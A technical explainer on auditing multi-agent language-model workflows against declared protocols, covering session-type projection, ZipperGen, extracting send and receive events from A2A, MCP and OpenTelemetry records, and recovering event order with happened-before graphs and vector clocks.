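The classical test is to attempt the projection and see whether every merge succeeds. This is fast. *Top-Down or Bottom-Up?*, which assumes that sender and receiver act at the same moment, proves that projection with plain merging takes time proportional to |G| log |G|, where |G| is the size of the global type. If every merge succeeds, the protocol is implementable, but some implementable protocols fail the test, and the result can depend on how the designer wrote the protocol. In *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata*, Li, Stutz and colleagues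 (2023) give an implementable protocol that classical projection rejects because a loop begins at an awkward place in one branch. Writing out the first pass through the loop separately does not change the protocol's behaviour, and most projection methods then accept it.

That trick fails on another of their examples. Agent p starts by choosing a left or a right branch and tells only q. On the left, q forwards one message to r straight away. In both branches, p then sends any number of further messages to q, and q forwards each of them to r twice. At the end, r must report to p which branch they were on. r can work this out because it has received an odd number of messages on the left and an even number on the right. But r's program has to switch back and forth between the two branches as it counts, and a merge that follows the structure of the global type can't build such a program.

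Li and colleagues separate building the programs from checking them. They turn the global type into a state machine and, for each agent, blank out every step that doesn't involve the agent. They then use a standard technique, the subset construction, to track the set of states the run could have reached given what the agent has seen. For Committer in version 1, the set after ?pass contains two states, one in the scan branch and one in the skip branch.

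Two conditions decide whether the resulting programs implement the protocol. Under *Send Validity*, if an agent can send a message from one place in its current set, it must be able to send the same message from every place in the set. Committer fails this condition because it may send merged only in the skip branch. *Receive Validity* applies when an agent could next receive from either of two senders, depending on the branch. When it takes one sender's message, that message must not also be available in the branch where it should have taken the other sender's message first. The method is complete, meaning it accepts every implementable global type, and for the others it can produce a run that shows what goes wrong. The prototype took 71.5 milliseconds on its slowest benchmark, a logging protocol with 13 agents, and less than one millisecond on most of the others.

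The method requires a single agent to decide at each fork, a condition called *sender-driven choice*. Li and Wies note that without this restriction, whether a protocol can be implemented is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every protocol. Even with the restriction, the programs can be much larger than the protocol. In one family of examples, an agent receives a string of letters and must send back the kth letter from the end. It has to remember the last k letters as it reads, so its program needs at least 2ᵏ states.

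Stutz had already proved in *Asynchronous Multiparty Session Type Implementability is Decidable* (2023) that implementability is decidable for global types that can always reach an end. The proof applies results about message sequence charts. In *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (2024), Li and Stutz extended the automata approach to protocols with conditions on data and found the exact complexity of deciding implementability for finite protocols. In 2026 Li and Wies showed that the complexity is the same for five delivery models, including separate queues, mailboxes and unordered delivery. *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* (2026) covers synchronous delivery, where no message waits in a queue.

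| Protocols | Question | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of charts | Condition 3 | co-NP-complete | Alur and colleagues |
| A finite list of charts | Implementable | polynomial time | Alur and colleagues |
| Chart graphs with bounded loops | Condition 3 | undecidable | Alur and colleagues |
| Chart graphs with bounded loops | Implementable | in EXPSPACE, PSPACE-hard | Alur and colleagues |
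| Global types that can always end | Implementable | in EXPSPACE | Stutz |
| Global types with sender-driven choice | Implementable | in PSPACE | Li and colleagues |
| Finite protocols, states listed one by one | Implementable | co-NP-complete | Li and Stutz; Li and Wies for five delivery models |
| Finite protocols, states described by formulas | Implementable | PSPACE-complete | Li and Stutz |
| Synchronous protocols that represent their runs unambiguously | Implementable | in EXPTIME | *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* |

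A problem is in PSPACE if the memory needed to solve it grows at most polynomially with the size of the protocol, in EXPSPACE if the memory grows at most exponentially, and in EXPTIME if the running time grows at most exponentially. For a co-NP-complete question, every "no" answer has a short proof, here a faulty run, but no known method finds such a proof quickly in every case. Loops are *bounded* when, within each loop, messages lead from every active agent to every other, directly or through other agents.

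The weaker property is harder to decide. Testing condition 3 may require combining parts of many different runs and checking whether they form a complete run. Deadlock-freedom can be tested step by step, by extending a partial run with a move that one agent's own view permits and checking whether the result is still the beginning of an allowed run. An auditor will therefore usually do better to test for implementability, even though the audit itself doesn't need deadlock-freedom.

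The polynomial result for finite lists is also of limited use because the list can be very long. A protocol with twenty yes-or-no choices in a row fits on a page, but it has about a million runs, and the list would need a chart for each.

Li and Wies find that the condition on sending is the same for every delivery model they consider, but the condition on receiving depends on the model. Suppose one agent streams any number of chunks to another and then sends "done". A first-in-first-out queue always delivers "done" last, but on an unordered network the receiver can never tell whether more chunks are on the way, so the protocol is not implementable there.

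One example, a task scheduler, failed on every asynchronous network until it was repaired. The scheduler can give a whole task to worker 1, which may then pass half of it to worker 2. Alternatively, it can give half to each worker, and worker 1 may then pass its half to worker 2. When worker 2 has only a message called "half" from worker 1, it can't tell whether to reply to the scheduler or wait for another half. With separate queues, renaming the message that worker 1 sends in the first case fixes this without adding messages. Agent developers who use one generic label such as "task" for all delegated work risk creating the same ambiguity.

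### ZipperGen

Bollig and colleagues avoid the question altogether. In ZipperGen, their system for language-model agents, every choice and loop has an owner, and projection adds whatever messages the other agents need in order to follow the owner's decisions. The code-merging job could look like this, leaving out declarations and the agents' own work:

```
msg Planner(change) -> Tester(change)
msg Tester(result) -> Committer(result)
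if needs_scan@Planner then {
    msg Planner(change) -> Security(change)
    msg Security(finding) -> Committer(finding)
} else { epsilon }
msg Committer(status) -> Planner(status)
```

The mark `@Planner` makes Planner the owner of the choice, and `epsilon` means that nothing happens. Projection goes through the program line by line and turns each message into a send for one agent, a receive for another, and nothing for the rest. For the `if`, ZipperGen collects the agents other than Planner that appear in either branch, here Security and Committer. Planner's program first sends each of them true or false, along with a tag that identifies the choice, and then carries out its own part of the branch. Security and Committer wait for the value and follow the corresponding branch. Tester appears in neither branch, so it receives nothing. Loops work the same way, with one broadcast for each iteration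 and another when the loop ends.

No merge can fail, because agents receive control messages identifying the branch and never have to infer it from later messages. Some protocols need such control messages under any method. Bollig and colleagues give the example of a loop in which A tosses a coin until it comes up tails, while B performs one step per toss. B can't determine how many steps to take without a message from A.

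With n agents, each decision requires up to n − 1 messages. In the example, a run with a scan takes seven messages, compared with six in version 2, and a run without one takes five under either protocol. The layout of the program can add messages and delays. If the designer puts Tester's message inside both branches, as in version 1, Planner has to inform Tester as well. Tester must then wait for Planner's decision before reporting its result, although it would report the same thing either way. Since a true-or-false message adds little overhead compared with a call to a language model, this waiting may matter more than the extra traffic. The total size of the programs grows at most in proportion to the number of agents times the size of the workflow.

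Bollig and colleagues prove freedom from deadlock. They also prove that any complete, fully matched combination of the agents' permitted logs becomes a run of the global workflow once the auditor deletes the control messages. The proof assistant Lean checked every result. For an auditor, the second result is the central result with condition 3 removed, because projection already guarantees that condition. The theorem covers only runs that finish and assumes every loop eventually ends.

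The logs must include the control messages during the check, though the auditor may delete them afterwards. If the two-deployer protocol ran in ZipperGen, with PlannerA as the owner, PlannerB's log would begin with the value PlannerA sent it, and deploying the other version would be a local error. Without the control messages, the logs would contain only !v1, ?v1, !v2 and ?v2, which pass every separate check. A logging layer that records only the content of agents' conversations would omit the control messages, so separate checks would no longer be sufficient.

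A language model can also write a ZipperGen workflow during the run. ZipperGen checks the workflow's types and data flow, projects it and executes it with the same guarantees. In a small arithmetic test with models from 2024 and 2025, all ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed these checks at the first attempt, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero. An auditor of such a system needs a saved copy of the generated workflow as well as the agents' logs, because no developer wrote the protocol in advance.

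## Turning agent records into send and receive events

A checker needs send and receive events such as !scan and ?scan, but deployed agents record web requests, task objects and timing data. The auditor has to translate these records into events. Some translation choices can change the verdict, so the auditor should make them before looking at the logs.

### What an A2A server keeps

A2A is a likely source of records, since more than 150 organisations have adopted it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Version 1.0, the first stable version, froze in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that it changed so many field names that almost everything the 2025 guides say about them is now wrong. Logs from before and after the change therefore need different parsers.

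In each A2A exchange, one agent acts as the client and sends a web request to the other, which acts as the server. The server answers with either a message, which completes the exchange, or a *task*, an object that represents a piece of ongoing work. The creator of each message chooses its identifier, and the server assigns one to each task. A *context identifier* groups related messages and tasks into a conversation. Each task has a current status, such as working or completed, with an optional timestamp.

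An auditor cannot rely on the tasks collected from each server to reconstruct the whole conversation. Tasks have a history field for messages, but the field is optional, and Google's specification lets each server decide which messages to keep there, without requiring any. Servers may leave out temporary status messages and anything the agents exchanged before the task existed, which can include the questions an agent asks before it agrees to start. A server may also return fewer messages than the client requested, and may eventually delete the task.

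The history of status changes is even harder to recover, because a task holds only its latest status. Version 0.2.1 of Google's specification had a placeholder for exposing earlier statuses, but version 1.0 has no such feature. Agents should return results as *artifacts*, which are outputs attached to the task, so a log that contains only messages may lack them. Some output is never stored. According to Aion's *Events Reference*, for example, the pieces of text that an agent streams for live display are not part of the task's stored state.

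The specification guarantees delivery order only within a stream, where the server sends updates over one open connection. The server must deliver updates in the order it generated them, and all open streams for the same task must carry the same sequence. A client that disconnects and reconnects can still miss some updates. The server can instead send push notifications by posting them to a web address the client registered. It must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures, and the delivery guarantees don't cover order.

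Separate requests can overtake each other if a client sends them at the same time. If the client waits for each response before sending the next request, the requests must reach the server in the order they were sent. Without evidence that the client waited, an auditor should assume unordered delivery.

The agents' own request logs are therefore better evidence than task histories. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends detailed logs that include task identifiers on both the client and the server, but the deployer has to set up this logging.

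### Tool calls and traces

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. Its records matter when the declared protocol treats a tool as a participant, such as the code host that carries out Committer's merge. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, in which each response repeats its request's identifier and one-way notifications have no identifier. A tool call is easy to label because it names a tool from a known list. Assigning messages to sessions is harder. Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* reports that the July 2026 version of MCP moved to a stateless core, so an auditor shouldn't count on MCP to supply a session identifier.

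OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does across several services. Its basic record is the *span*, which covers one operation. Each span has an identifier, start and end times, and usually a link to the parent span that led to it. Spans with the same trace identifier form a trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative-AI agents define spans for operations such as invoking an agent or running a tool. The conventions include an optional conversation identifier, and deployers must opt in to recording message content.

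A service that calls another can pass the trace identifier and its own span identifier in a web header, and the receiving service then records its span as a child of the caller's. Google recommends this for A2A. The information passed along also includes sampling decisions, meaning whether to keep the trace, according to the documentation of AgentHub, a small agent-messaging project. Many systems keep only a fraction of their traces to save storage. That is enough for measuring speed, but an auditor needs every event in a session, and if each company samples separately, some agents' logs will be kept while others from the same session are discarded.

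| A checker needs | A2A 1.0 | MCP | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | only "client" or "server"; the agent's identity is in the login details of the web request | the client or server end of the connection | the service that recorded the span |
| Receiver | the address the client called | the other end of the connection | the service that recorded the child span, if it recorded one |
| Label | none, unless the agents add a field | method and tool name | operation name; message content is optional |
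| Message identifier | on every message, but not on status updates | on requests and responses, but not on notifications | none; a span identifier marks an operation |
| Session identifier | context and task identifiers, which servers normally assign | not reliably | trace identifier; optional conversation identifier |
| Position in the local order | order within a stream; optional status timestamps | none | start and end times |

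No column is complete, although an agent's own logger could supply all six items with one line per event:

```
Planner   seq 12   send   to Security   type scan   message m-17   session s-204
```

The sequence number increases by one with each event that Planner records, so Planner's local order doesn't depend on timestamps.

### One exchange, four events

Suppose that Planner, in version 2, uses A2A to ask Security for a scan. The request has message identifier m-17 and a data field that gives its type as scan. It has no context identifier, because the two agents have not been in contact before. Security's server responds with a task that has identifier t-8, context identifier x-3 and status "submitted". This makes four events:

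| What happens | Planner's log | Security's log |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves Planner | !scan | |
| The request reaches Security | | ?scan |
| The response leaves Security | | !submitted |
| The response reaches Planner | ?submitted | |

Agents often log a request and its response as one record, although they are two messages. For example, an A2A library from General Intelligence Systems records one span per call, which holds both the request's identifier and the type of response. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems record their work, describes tool-call logs in which a single record likewise holds the call, its arguments and its result. The survey splits this record into a call and an output, with a link between them.

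An auditor can split spans in a similar way. The start and end of Planner's span approximate !scan and ?submitted, and those of Security's span approximate ?scan and !submitted. Splitting doesn't work for a streamed response, where one span can cover dozens of messages, so the auditor needs a record of each update.

Events can end up in the wrong order if each call's record isn't split into a send and a receipt. By default, an A2A request stays open until the task finishes or needs more input, and a logger may write its record only then. If Planner sends test and then scan without waiting, and Security finishes first, Planner's log will list scan before test. An auditor who reads the lines in order will get !scan !test, which version 2 forbids, even though Planner followed the protocol. The auditor can avoid this by placing each send at the start of its call and each receipt at the end, using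 Planner's own clock.

The response also adds a message that version 2 doesn't have. An A2A server always returns something, but in version 2 Security reports to Committer and never replies to Planner. The auditor can delete !submitted and ?submitted as acknowledgements, which leaves !scan and ?scan. In another protocol the response might be the test result, so the auditor shouldn't delete every response and needs a list of which ones count as protocol messages.

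That list shouldn't depend on whether the server answered with a message or a task. A tutorial on Google's developer forum, *A2A protocol*, suggests that an agent start a timer and answer with a message if the result is ready in time, or with a task if it isn't. The same answer can then appear in either form, depending on how busy the server was.

Some formats record only one side of an exchange. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional log that contains only the requests an agent makes to tools and other agents. Security's log in this format would show that it sent clear, but not that it received scan. The auditor might infer the missing receipt from Planner's log, reasoning that a successful response proves the request arrived.

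This can hide a violation. In the suspect run, Security sent clear and Committer merged without recording its receipt. Security's log might well contain a successful response from Committer's server. If the auditor inserted ?clear into Committer's log just before !merged because of that response, the run would pass. But the response shows only that clear arrived, possibly after the merge.

?clear should mark the moment when the message enters the model's input, because the protocol requires Committer to have the clearance before it acts. Committer's server can accept clear and leave it in a queue while the language model is deciding whether to merge, so even a correct arrival time may be too early. The A2A records may not show when the message entered the model's input. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for A2A servers, stores tasks in the A2A format but keeps conversation context separately,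 in a format that varies by agent.

### Labelling free text

A protocol has a finite set of message types, but language-model agents often write free text. Tester might send Committer "All green here, merge when Security is happy", which an auditor would probably label as a *pass* message. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists what a part of an A2A message can contain: text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The agents have to agree on message types themselves. Task statuses come from a fixed list, but they describe the work's progress rather than its outcome, so a test run that finds three bugs still counts as completed.

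The most reliable solution is for the sender's software to put the message type in a structured field that both agents log. This works best if the model has a separate function for each type, so that it can send a `pass` message only by calling the `pass` function. If the model writes both the type and the text freely, they may not match. For example, a message of type `clear` might describe a vulnerability.

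Schema validation checks that each message has an allowed type and the fields that type requires. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines A2A message types for negotiation, such as offer, counter-offer, accept and reject. A layer between the agents checks each message against the rules before delivery and can repair it. Validation catches a missing or unknown type, but it doesn't detect when an agent has chosen the wrong one of the allowed types.

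A layer like this also complicates the logs. If it repairs a message, the sender may have logged the original and the receiver the repaired version. If it rejects a message, the sender may have logged a send with no matching receive event. Either the auditor needs the layer's log too, or the agents should record a send only after the message passes the check.

For logs that already exist, the only option may be to classify the messages afterwards, with a parser or another language model. Mistakes in this step can greatly affect the results. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models, and their parser misidentified some outcomes. After they corrected these errors, one model's unstructured negotiations had a success rate of about 97%, and the remaining gap was much smaller than the uncorrected results had suggested.

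Small error rates add up over a run. As an illustration, suppose that a classifier labels each message correctly 98% of the time and that its errors are independent. A skip run of version 2 has five messages, so the chance that all five labels are right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one conforming run in ten will contain a wrong label. In a skip run of version 2, any single wrong label makes the check fail, so each of these runs will normally cause a false alarm. If 10 runs in 1,000 break the protocol, the auditor will get about 95 false alarms from the other 990, and only about one alarm in ten will be real. Labeling every message correctly in 99% of conforming five-message runs would require about 99.8% accuracy per label.

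A classifier's errors probably won't be independent, since an agent that words its messages oddly will tend to do so every time. The classifier might then get nearly every run right for one agent and nearly every run wrong for another. The auditor should test it on messages from each agent and not rely on overall accuracy.

Labelling the sender's and receiver's copies separately would require ten labels for the same run, and all ten would be right in only about 82% of runs. But if two copies of a message have the same text and get different labels, the auditor knows one label is wrong and can look at the message. Wrong labels can also hide violations, for instance if the classifier labels a vulnerability report "clear".

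Free text creates two further problems. One message can combine two events, which the auditor then has to separate, as when Planner asks Security for a scan and mentions a deadline in the same sentence. Agents also send messages the protocol doesn't mention. A2A has a status for tasks that need more input, so an agent can stop and ask which branch to test, but version 2 has no type for that question. The auditor can ignore such messages or count them as violations, but should choose the rule before the check, because otherwise it is easy to dismiss an inconvenient message as irrelevant.

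### Retries and duplicates

An agent that gets no response may send its request again. If the retry has the same message identifier, the auditor can recognise it as a copy. In A2A, servers may use the identifier to detect duplicates, but they don't have to, so one server might ignore the second scan message while another runs the scan again.

If the protocol treats copies as one message, the auditor can keep the first send and the first receipt and drop the rest. This also works when the first copy never arrived, because the log will still contain one receipt. But if the server created two tasks for the same message identifier, the agent did the work twice. The auditor should keep a note of this because, although a repeated scan wastes only a little time, a repeated payment might matter a great deal.

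Message identifiers don't help identify retries if the software creates a new one for each attempt. Dropped connections can have a similar effect. According to KubeMQ's *SSE Behavior*, the documentation for a messaging gateway, a client that reconnects after losing a stream starts a new request and loses any undelivered updates. The logs then contain two requests that look like separate pieces of work. Removing repeated labels would fix this case, but it would also delete a second scan request that Planner meant to send.

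Status updates are harder to deduplicate because they have no message identifier. The same completion can reach a client as the response to its original request and again as a push notification, and the server may send the notification more than once. A client that polls (asks for the status at intervals) may see "completed" every time. The auditor can treat updates with the same task, status and timestamp as copies. But the timestamp is optional, and without it the auditor cannot tell whether a task stopped twice to ask for input or stopped once and was reported twice.

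### Separating parallel sessions

A2A's context identifier can be both too narrow and too broad to identify sessions of a protocol with several agents, although Splunk, which makes monitoring software, uses it to group agents' interactions into sessions.

A context identifier may not cover a whole run, because each server may create its own. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that the client's first message normally has no context identifier and that the server supplies one in its reply. A scan run of version 2 has six messages, each between a different client and server, so it could have six context identifiers. Documentation from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, describes the same behavior in a chain of brokers (programs that pass requests between agents). Each server creates new context and task identifiers, and the middle broker keeps the mapping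 between the two sets. An auditor would need that mapping to connect the logs.

A context identifier can be too broad to identify a single run, because one conversation may include several runs. If a developer asks for two changes in the same conversation, both may have the same identifier. Task identifiers would separate the two changes at any one server, but they don't connect the work of different servers.

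A better approach is to create a single session identifier at the start of the run. In Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, the program that receives a request creates a trace identifier, and the system forwards it unchanged with each message about that task. OpenTelemetry's trace identifier can also serve as the session identifier if every agent passes it on. If one agent starts a new trace when it contacts the next, the session's records are split between two identifiers.

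Errors in sorting logs into sessions are easy to mistake for protocol violations. Suppose a scan run and a skip run of version 1 overlap, and the auditor mixes up Committer's two logs. The scan session will then look exactly like the suspect run, even though both runs conformed. Before blaming an agent for such a failure, the auditor should confirm that the four logs belong to the same session.

### What the provenance survey finds missing

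Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on *provenance*, the record of which inputs and steps led to an agent's output. Far fewer of these works focus on several agents than on tools or memory, and the reviewers call for a common trace format. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from an agent's inputs to its final answer, so there is little evidence about how complete agents' records are in practice. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some systems, and no independent second coder checked their ratings.

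Their own proposal is a graph that links steps and pieces of content. Two of its nine kinds of link would help a protocol checker. A "generate" link can connect the step that sends a message to the message, and a "use" link can connect the message to the step that receives it. Software can record both automatically. If two agents use the same message identifier, these links give the auditor a matching send and receipt.

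Wang and colleagues use timestamps to record the order of steps, rather than a "came before" link in the graph, because a step can follow another without depending on it. That makes sense for explaining an answer, but a protocol checker needs the order of each agent's steps even when they are unrelated, so the agents should also record sequence numbers.

The survey also distinguishes between links that the software recorded, links that a person or model inferred later, and links that the agent itself reported. It would be useful to distinguish events the same way. A ?clear from Committer's own logger is stronger evidence than one the auditor deduced from Security's log, and a label from a structured field is usually stronger than one from a classifier. If a failure depends on a deduced event or a guessed label, the auditor should recheck that item first.

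Wang and colleagues reviewed monitoring and provenance systems and found that the systems' descriptions don't mention signatures or other ways to detect tampering with the logs. An auditor of such a system has to trust whoever holds the log. In a check across companies, that will often be the company whose agent is under review.

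## Matching messages and recovering order without a shared clock

After the raw records are converted into send and receive events, the auditor can work out how much of the happened-before relation they establish. This step doesn't use the protocol, so it also tests the logs. Some sets of logs couldn't have come from any run of any protocol, and the auditor should check for this before accusing an agent.

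### Building the order and testing it

The auditor draws a graph with one node for each event. An arrow goes from each event to the next one in the same log, and from each send to the receipt of the same message. One event happened before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The suspect run has nine events, with five arrows between consecutive events in its four logs and four more for the messages test, scan, pass and merged. Nobody logged a receipt of clear, so no arrow leaves Security's !clear.

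The auditor next looks for a cycle, a path of arrows that leads from an event back to itself. An event on a cycle would have happened before itself, and Lamport excludes systems where this can occur because they "do not seem to be physically meaningful". At least one arrow in the cycle must therefore be wrong, whatever the protocol allows. Either a log lists its events in the wrong order, or the auditor has paired a receipt with the wrong send.

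Suppose that Committer twice asks Security to recheck a change, and Security clears it both times:

| Agent | Log |
|---|---|
| Committer | !recheck ?clear !recheck ?clear |
| Security | ?recheck !clear ?recheck !clear |

Nothing is wrong with these logs, but the auditor would create a cycle by pairing Committer's first ?clear with Security's second !clear. This mistaken pairing puts Security's second !clear before Committer's first ?clear. However, Committer's first ?clear comes before its second !recheck, which comes before Security's second ?recheck, which comes before Security's second !clear.

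A badly ordered log has the same effect. If Planner's logger in version 1 wrote ?merged above !test, a path would run from !test through Tester and Committer to ?merged and back to !test. The cycle narrows the search for the bad arrow to a few candidates but doesn't identify which one it is.

If the graph has no cycle, the logs are physically possible, but they can still break the protocol, as those of the suspect run do. The auditor can also pair messages wrongly without creating a cycle. For example, if Planner sends two scan requests and Security receives both before it answers either, the graph has no cycle under either pairing, and both pairings are possible on an unordered network.

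Lamport assumes that the events of each process form a sequence, which isn't always true of an agent that runs several model calls at once. He says it would be trivial to extend the definition to a process that splits into subprocesses. The auditor can give each parallel branch its own line in the graph and add arrows where the branches split and rejoin.

### Why message identifiers matter

The whole test takes time proportional to the number of events, n, if two things are true. Every message has a unique identifier that both agents log, and each ordered pair of agents has its own first-in-first-out queue that never fills up. The test then has three steps:

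1. *Match the messages.* Store each send under its identifier, then look up the identifier of each receipt. A receipt without a send is an error, as is a second receipt of the same message.
2. *Check the queues.* In each queue, the first receipt must match the first send, the second receipt the second send, and so on. Any messages that nobody received must come at the end.
3. *Look for a cycle.* Repeatedly remove an event that has no incoming arrows, along with its outgoing arrows. If this removes every event, the order of removal is a possible order for the whole run. If some events remain and none of them is free of incoming arrows, they contain a cycle.

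The first two steps process each event a fixed number of times. In the graph used by the third step, each event has at most two incoming arrows, one from the previous event in its log and, for a receipt, one from the matching send. The graph therefore has fewer than 2n arrows, and the procedure removes each once.

All the sends to a queue are in one agent's log and all the receipts are in another's, so those two logs are enough to check whether the messages came out in the right order, without searching through interleavings. Any interleaving that follows the arrows will also obey the queues.

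Even without identifiers, the queues would let the auditor match sends and receipts by position. But a single missing record would then shift every later pair. If Planner sends Tester five test requests and Tester's logger drops the second receipt, the auditor will pair the third receipt with the second send, the fourth with the third, and so on. With identifiers, a missing record affects only its own message.

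On an unordered network, the auditor cannot match messages to receipts by their position in the logs. Ten requests with the same label can be paired with their receipts in 3,628,800 ways, although some pairings can usually be ruled out because they would create a cycle in the order of events. Lamport notes that message numbers and acknowledgements can replace ordered, reliable delivery. Where records have no identifiers, as with A2A's status updates, the auditor may have to match them by content and time.

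### When agents share a queue

Some deployments don't have a separate queue for each pair of agents. Several planners might post jobs to a shared board, from which any free worker takes the next one. *Testing Message-Passing Concurrency* (Shi, Møldrup and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation for threads in a program that communicate through channels. An auditor can treat the threads as agents and the channels as first-in-first-out queues. Any agent may send to or receive from any queue, and a queue may have a limited capacity. The problem is to decide from the local logs alone, without a protocol, whether any run could have produced them.

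The answer depends heavily on whether the auditor knows which send matches each receipt. In the table, n is the number of events, t the number of agents, m the number of queues and k the largest queue capacity.

| Matching | Agents and queues | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | two agents, queues that never fill | NP-complete |
| Unknown | one queue, with capacity 0 or 1 | NP-complete |
| Unknown | any | at most on the order of nᵗ⁺¹ · tᵏᵐ⁺¹ steps |
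| Known | three agents, five queues that never fill | NP-complete |
| Known | any | at most on the order of t · nᵗ⁺¹ · (k!)ᵐ steps |
| Known | communication graph without cycles; each queue never fills or has capacity 0 or 1 | on the order of n² steps |
| Known | every queue has capacity 0, so each message arrives as it is sent | on the order of n steps |

If the matching is unknown, the problem stays NP-complete even when all messages are identical. The general bounds are polynomial when the number of agents, the number of queues and the queue capacities are all fixed, but the number of agents appears in the exponent.

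The result for two agents doesn't contradict the linear test above, because here both agents may send to the same queue. Their logs don't show whose message went in first, so they don't show whose came out first either.

The quadratic result concerns a graph that joins two agents if they share a queue. If a planner talks to each worker through a separate queue, this graph is a star, which has no cycles. Shi and colleagues prove that when the graph has no cycles, the auditor can check each connected pair of agents separately. For every two events in a pair's logs, the check uses a yes-or-no variable for which came first. Most of the rules about queues link only two of these variables at a time, and a fast algorithm exists for such problems. Transitivity, the rule that if a precedes b and b precedes c then a precedes c, links three. But with two agents, at least two of any three events are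 in the same log, so their order is already known and at most two of the variables are unknown.

Shi and colleagues also show that no algorithm can run much faster than quadratic time, even for two agents, unless a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Version 1 has a cycle in this graph because Planner, Tester and Committer all exchange messages with each other. The cycle doesn't matter if each ordered pair of agents has its own queue, because the linear test then applies.

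A mailbox is also easy if the matching is known and the mailbox never fills. Only one agent reads from it, so that agent's log gives the order in which messages came out, which must be the order in which they went in. The auditor adds an arrow from each of those sends to the next, and from the last of them to every send that nobody received. The cycle test still takes linear time. The extra arrows also recover some order that separate queues would leave open, such as Tester's !pass before Security's !clear in a proper scan run of version 1. The same reasoning works for a queue with one sender and many readers. For queues that never fill, all the hard cases therefore involve a queue with several senders and several readers, like the shared job board.

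Agents that also work on the same files may be harder to check. Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2025), in *Checking Consistency of Event-driven Traces*, studied programs whose parts have mailboxes and also share memory. For these programs, checking whether a trace is possible is NP-complete even with a bounded number of parts. The check takes polynomial time if no part sends a message while processing one, but most agents would not meet that condition.

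### How far the checker scales

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real logs are often much easier. Shi and colleagues recorded executions of open-source programs in Go, a programming language with built-in channels. They kept the order within each thread and which send matched which receive, but discarded the order between threads. This gave them 103 instances, each known to have a valid order.

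Two versions of the checker were tested. The basic version searches through the sets of events that could have happened by some point in the run. The second version first adds every ordering constraint that the queues imply. For example, if one send to a queue must come before another, their messages must be received in the same order, which may force further orderings elsewhere. If the added constraints create a cycle, the checker rejects the logs without a search.

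| Instance | Basic version | Version with forced orders |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million events, 6 threads, 3 channels | 8.2 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 35,499 events, 2,122 threads, 14,502 channels | no answer within 3 hours | 10,476 seconds |
| All 103 | 42 solved | 96 solved |

A general-purpose constraint solver solved nine of the 103 instances. The number of threads and channels mattered more than the number of events. The stronger version took 1.4 seconds to solve an instance with 653 events, 53 threads and 348 channels, a size that may be more relevant to agents.

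Shi and colleagues also damaged the matching in each instance by making at least five random changes to it. The logs became impossible in 91 cases and stayed possible in nine, and the checkers ran out of time or memory on the other three. Checking therefore usually detects wrong matches in busy logs, but not always. An auditor's mistakes will tend to involve similar messages sent close together, and swapping those is less likely to create a cycle than making random changes.

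### Lamport clocks and vector clocks

Agents can also record order while they run, by attaching counters to their messages. In a *Lamport clock*, each agent has one counter that starts at zero. The agent adds 1 for each event, and every message carries the sender's current value. When an agent receives a message, it raises its counter to the message's value if that is higher, and then adds 1.

A *vector clock*, which Fidge and Mattern introduced in the late 1980s, is a list of counters, one for each agent. Each agent keeps a copy, adds 1 to its own entry for each event, and includes the whole list in every message it sends. When an agent receives a message, it sets each entry to the larger of its current value and the value in the message, then adds 1 to its own entry.

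In the suspect run, the clocks would read:

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (Planner, Tester, Security, Committer) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner !test | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Planner !scan | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tester ?test | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Tester !pass | 3 | 1, 2, 0, 0 |
| Security ?scan | 3 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
| Security !clear | 4 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Committer ?pass | 4 | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| Committer !merged | 5 | 1, 2, 0, 2 |
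| Planner ?merged | 6 | 3, 2, 0, 2 |

For the last row, Planner's list was 2, 0, 0, 0 and the merged message carried 1, 2, 0, 2. Taking the larger value in each position gives 2, 2, 0, 2. Planner then adds 1 to its own entry, which makes the list 3, 2, 0, 2.

If one event happened before another, its Lamport clock is lower, but a lower clock doesn't prove that one event happened before another. Security's !clear has clock 4 and Committer's !merged has 5, so an auditor who sorted the events by Lamport clock would put the clearance before the merge, as in a proper scan run, even though the two events are concurrent. Lamport clocks can only rule orders out. Since 5 is not lower than 4, the merge did not happen before the clearance in the happened-before sense, and two events with the same clock must be concurrent. Lamport also produces a complete order by breaking ties with a fixed ranking of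 the agents. That order is compatible with happened-before, but it is only one of the 55 possible orders for the suspect run.

Vector clocks recover happened-before exactly. To find out whether an event of Security's happened before an event of Committer's, the auditor checks whether the Security entry in the first event's clock is no larger than the Security entry in the second's. That entry is 2 for Security's !clear and 0 for Committer's !merged, so the clearance did not happen before the merge. The Committer entry is 2 for !merged and 0 for !clear, so the merge did not happen before the clearance either.

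The entries also show what could have influenced a decision. Committer's !merged has a 1 in Planner's entry, which covers Planner's !test but not its !scan, so no chain of messages could have told Committer that Planner had asked for a scan. This supports blaming the design of version 1 rather than Committer.

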